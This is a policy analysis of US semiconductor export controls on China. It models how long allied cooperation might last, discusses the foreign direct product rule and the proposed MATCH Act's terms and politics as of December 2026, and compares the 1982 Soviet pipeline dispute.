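Allen and Benson's two figures imply that the American controls last only as long as the least committed supplier country supports them. Suppose China needs 20 years to replace a machine on its own and two years with foreign help. If Japan starts selling China a substitute after three years, China recovers in year five, 15 years earlier than it would have alone, even if every other supplier country still supports the controls.

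The Netherlands matters most for immersion scanners and Japan for ordinary etchers, while either country alone could supply China with atomic layer deposition tools. For optical inspection and metal deposition tools, an ally that stopped supporting the export controls would need years to help China much.

### How long an ally might stay

A simple model shows how the two figures interact. Let T be the number of years China needs on its own, and p the chance that an ally leaves the controls in any given year. The ally is certain to be taking part at the start of year one. The probability is 1 − p at the start of year two, (1 − p)² at the start of year three, and so on. Adding up these probabilities over T years gives the expected time until the ally leaves, capped at T and counting the year in which it leaves:

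expected years = (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) / p

With a 10% chance each year that a supplier country leaves, the export controls would last about 8.8 years on average if China needs 20 years to replace the equipment on its own, and about 5.7 years if it needs eight.

| Chance of leaving each year | T = 20 years | T = 8 years | T = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
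| 20% | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

These figures are only illustrative. They assume that the risk is the same every year regardless of what happened in earlier years, that T is fixed from the start, and that an ally either takes part fully or leaves for good.

The sooner China can make the machines itself, the less time allied cooperation adds, because withholding a machine has little effect once China can make its own. Halving the yearly risk from 10% to 5% adds four years if China needs 20 years, one year if it needs eight, and about three months if it needs four.

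China would also need time to recover after an ally left. If that took two years and the risk of an ally leaving was 10% a year, China would recover after an average of 10.5 years when T is 20, 6.7 years when T is 8, and 3.9 years when T is 4. Without any allied cooperation, it would recover in two years whatever the value of T. Cooperation would therefore delay China's recovery by an average of 8.5, 4.7 or 1.9 years.

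The controls are more likely to fail if a second ally could supply the same machine. If two allies each have an independent 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves that year is 19%, and the expected time the controls last, for T = 20, falls from 8.8 to 5.2 years. If one ally has a 2% chance and the other 20%, the combined risk is 21.6%, nearly all of it from the less committed ally.

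The 10% annual chance of each country leaving is an assumption, but four years is too short a record to rule it out. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has left since January 2023, which makes almost eight country-years without a departure. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10%. This evidence is thin, because even if each country had a 10% chance of leaving every year, there would still have been a 43% chance that both stayed for four years.

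The risk that an ally leaves the export controls changes from year to year, with elections, trade disputes and Chinese retaliation. In October 2025, for example, China blocked exports from the Chinese operations of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. An ally can also leave without announcing it, by approving more licences.

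### The foreign direct product rule in use

Washington's main threat against backfilling is the foreign direct product rule. A company that violates it risks fines and, more seriously, an order cutting it off from American parts and technology.

The rule worked very well against Huawei in 2020. TSMC made Huawei's most advanced chips with American equipment. After the Commerce Department extended the rule to chips Huawei designed, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments that September. Washington did not need Taiwan to pass a similar rule. But TSMC had no substitute for its American machines, and it had other customers for the capacity Huawei had used. A Japanese toolmaker with few American parts and many Chinese customers has much less reason to obey.

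Washington has been more cautious with Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. Its October 2023 rule covered some of ASML's older immersion scanners, but less than a year later the Dutch government took over their licensing. The US rule seems to have persuaded the Dutch government to impose the controls Washington wanted. Taking over the licensing also met the Dutch government's wish to have the final say.

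The December 2024 rules follow the same approach on a larger scale. One foreign direct product rule covers certain advanced machines bound for anywhere in China, and another covers a wider range of equipment bound for particular companies on the Entity List. The Commerce Department exempted Japan and the Netherlands but can withdraw the exemptions, which still puts pressure on both governments as long as they believe Washington would accept the diplomatic damage.

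### Where enforcement fails

The exemptions leave the most important gap, because Tokyo Electron can still sell Japanese-built etchers to companies that Lam may not supply.

American companies found another gap in the controls by moving production abroad. The December 2024 rules closed part of it, because they do not exempt Malaysia. Even so, American officials find it harder to check a machine made in Penang, Malaysia, than one made in California. Companies that moved production there also have little basis for complaint when Japanese rivals offer the same customers machines with no American parts.

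Washington is also slow to add new companies to the Entity List, and until it does, companies such as Pengjin High-Tech can import American machines. Foreign governments can't easily justify restricting a fab before Washington does.

Washington has also weakened its own case by approving many licences to supply SMIC. A Dutch or Japanese minister could reasonably ask why an ally should give up sales to customers that American companies still supply.

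### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would replace much of this bargaining with a deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, set out its terms in an April version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Allies would have to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones by the deadline, or the United States would extend its own controls to their exports.

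The bill covers "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that China does not make in high volume to a standard comparable to the market leader's. Officials would draw up the list, but it would have to include everything that the United States or an ally already refuses by default to license for China. It would also have to include several whole categories from the American control list, one of which appears to cover ASML's older immersion scanners. Officials would consider adding parts such as lasers, optics and electrostatic chucks. No company could sell listed equipment anywhere in China without a licence, except to fabs that foreign companies already own there.

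Stricter rules would apply to three groups of Chinese facilities:

- fabs that make advanced chips;
- all facilities of SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT, if American rules already restricted the company on 1 January 2026;
- all facilities of Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment.

For these companies, the controls would cover almost any item with American content, including ordinary etchers. SMIC could no longer get general-purpose machines by ordering them for a fab that officially makes older chips. Chinese toolmakers would lose foreign components, a problem for Aishengna, which gets many of the critical parts for its immersion scanners from Japan.

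Servicing equipment at these facilities would also require a licence. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. It is less clear how often officials would approve these licences, because the bill explicitly sets a presumption of denial for sales but not for servicing.

Baumgartner's original bill gave allies 150 days to act. The April version allows 240.

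| Days after the bill becomes law | What happens |
|---|---|
| 90 | Officials finish identifying equipment and facilities to control |
| 120 | They report to Congress on talks with allies |
| 240 | They certify that all supplier countries have matched the controls, or list those that have not |
| 300 | Latest date for that decision if the Commerce Department uses its one waiver |

The Commerce Department could grant the 60-day waiver only once, and only if it certified that the delay served national security and that allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. After the deadline, it would have to control exports from every country listed as noncompliant. It could remove the exemptions in the December 2024 rules or restrict how foreign companies use American components. The threshold for American content would be zero, and a single chip made with American technology would be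 enough to subject a product to the controls.

The definition of a supplier country is broad because the least committed ally could undermine the controls. It covers any country that makes key equipment or components, except China and a few other adversaries. That probably includes Germany, South Korea and Malaysia as well as Japan and the Netherlands. If an ally complied but later weakened its controls, even by approving licences more freely, Washington would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days.

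The deadline gives Chinese fabs time to stockpile, a risk noted in the bill. ASML expects to sell China about €8.9 billion of equipment and services in 2026. At that rate, China could buy almost €6 billion more in 240 days, even without a rush of orders.

The act would also expire after five years. If it became law at the end of 2026, it would lapse at the end of 2031, just before the earliest date the AI Futures Project gives for large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese immersion scanners. The Commerce Department could probably keep the controls under its existing powers, but Congress would no longer require it to.

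In June, Baumgartner offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would have officials consult allies when choosing which equipment and facilities to control. It would also let them keep some certifications and reports to Congress confidential, which might help a foreign government that wanted to cooperate quietly. The Commerce Department would no longer need three other departments to agree to a waiver. The revised text kept the 240 days, the single waiver and the five-year limit.

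### The act in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the MATCH Act was in the text of the defence bill that House Republicans released, but it was not yet law. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said this version was softer than the original, so some of the April and June provisions may have changed. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China is currently allowed to buy.

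The act's prospects had shifted within days. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Democratic senator Ruben Gallego then called the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on the morning of the release. The act's inclusion in the House text makes a delay less likely but does not rule one out.

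### Supporters and opponents

The act would mainly affect older immersion scanners, components, servicing and general-purpose equipment. Export controls already bar ASML from selling China its EUV scanners or its best immersion scanners, so Baumgartner's argument that the act would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" out of China describes its effect poorly.

Supporters have a better argument when they point out that national rules differ. If Lam may not supply a fab but Tokyo Electron may, the United States loses the sale and China gets the machine anyway. The bill calls for "a level global playing field" in its statement of purpose and bars officials from using the waiver in ways that would put American companies at a disadvantage. Some American toolmakers would therefore gain from stricter rules for their rivals. Their commercial interest doesn't make the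 argument wrong, since a control that only moves sales from one country to another does little for security.

The Dutch government objects to the act mainly on grounds of sovereignty. It formally rejected the act in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and said later that month that it would not let others dictate to the Netherlands, according to ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had already held talks in Washington in June, after which NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as irritated. In December he cut short a trip to the Gulf to lobby in Washington again, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026). EenVandaag's *Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet'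 tegen te houden* (2026) reported that the prime minister was joining the effort.

The Dutch also have a lot of money at stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, nearly all that ASML expects to earn in China in a year. Boero's *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (2026) reports that the company publicly opposed the act on 9 December, warning of knock-on effects across the chip industry. ASML could absorb the loss more easily than in 2024, because the AI boom has raised its sales elsewhere.

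Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination with Washington. He also said Europe's existing controls did not leak. That may be true of the rules as written, but they let ASML supply some spare parts without a licence and service machines in advanced fabs, both of which Washington wants to stop.

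The Japanese government had taken no clear steps to match the act either, and Tokyo Electron depends on China even more than ASML does. Many of Tokyo Electron's machines compete directly with American ones, so Washington has more reason to worry about backfilling from Japan than from any other country.

China called the plan to add the act and two other chip measures to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Beijing has a strong interest in encouraging European resistance, because a single ally's refusal would save Chinese chipmakers years.

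### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

Washington has tried to impose its controls on allied companies before, and had to give up within five months. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. As a result, Japan's Komatsu took over much of Caterpillar's Soviet business in pipe-laying machines.

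In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made American designs under licence, including turbines based on General Electric's technology. The British and French governments ordered companies to honour their contracts. In response, Washington cut several of those companies off from American goods and technology.

In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver seismic sensors bound for the Soviet Union. The company had refused because of the American ban, but the court found that international law gave the United States no authority to apply the ban to the sale. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, when the allies agreed to work on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

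The precedent suggests that allied governments may order their companies to defy Washington if they think it has gone too far, but it is less helpful for predicting who would win today. In 1982 the Europeans wanted the pipeline, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments have their own security reasons for keeping some machines from China. European industry also had a way round the ban, because a French company, Alsthom, held a licence to make the crucial turbine rotors. ASML has no such alternative for the light sources in its EUV scanners, which its engineers in San Diego developed. Even if a Dutch minister ordered ASML to deliver a scanner, he or she could not make an American supplier keep sending parts.

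### Whether pressure preserves the controls

Supporters of the MATCH Act believe that pressure keeps allies compliant, while critics warn that it drives foreign suppliers to remove American technology and so escape American control. There is some evidence for both claims.

American allies have repeatedly restricted exports to China after pressure from Washington. The Dutch stopped licensing EUV exports there in 2019, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to new controls in January 2023, and the Dutch then tightened theirs twice more. The two governments might have done some of this anyway, for their own reasons, and they did less than Washington wanted, particularly to restrict equipment servicing.

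The evidence that suppliers are removing American technology is mostly anecdotal and comes largely from what one person in the industry told CSIS about Japanese toolmakers.

A company's incentive to remove American parts from its machines depends on how the rules count American content. Suppose a Japanese machine sells for $5 million and contains $1.5 million of controlled American parts, or 30%. The company would have to replace $250,000 worth of parts to get down to a 25% threshold, and $1 million worth to get down to 10%. With a threshold of zero and a rule that counts every chip made with American technology, the machine would remain controlled even if the company replaced nearly all the American parts. The MATCH Act would therefore make partial removal pointless, but give companies a much stronger reason to attempt complete removal over many years.

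The two claims are compatible, because pressure can work within months while redesigning machines takes years. Suppose pressure lowers an ally's yearly chance of dropping the controls from 10% to 5% for five years, after which its companies need American technology less and the chance rises to 20%. The controls end when the ally drops them or China can replace the machine, whichever comes first. If China needs eight years on its own, pressure raises the controls' expected duration from 5.7 to 6.4 years. If China needs 20, pressure lowers it from 8.8 to 8.3. Under these assumptions, pressure prolongs the controls when China is close to replacing the machine and shortens them slightly when it is far away.

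However, suppliers could escape the controls more easily with some machines than with others. EUV scanners will take China the longest to replace, but they are also the hardest to build without American technology, and the Dutch have shown no sign of wanting to sell them to China, so pressure adds little. Japanese etchers are easier to build without American parts, but Chinese etchers are improving so quickly that keeping Japanese ones out would probably delay China by only a few years.

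Washington could gain the most time by restricting older immersion scanners and their parts and servicing. China probably needs another six to 12 years to make 7 nm chips in volume on its own scanners, but ASML still supplies it with machines that can do so now. ASML could use lasers from Japan's Gigaphoton instead of American ones, but it would struggle to replace every chip made with American technology. Washington therefore has real power over these sales, but if it uses that power against the Dutch government's wishes, it could lose Dutch cooperation on EUV, which matters more.
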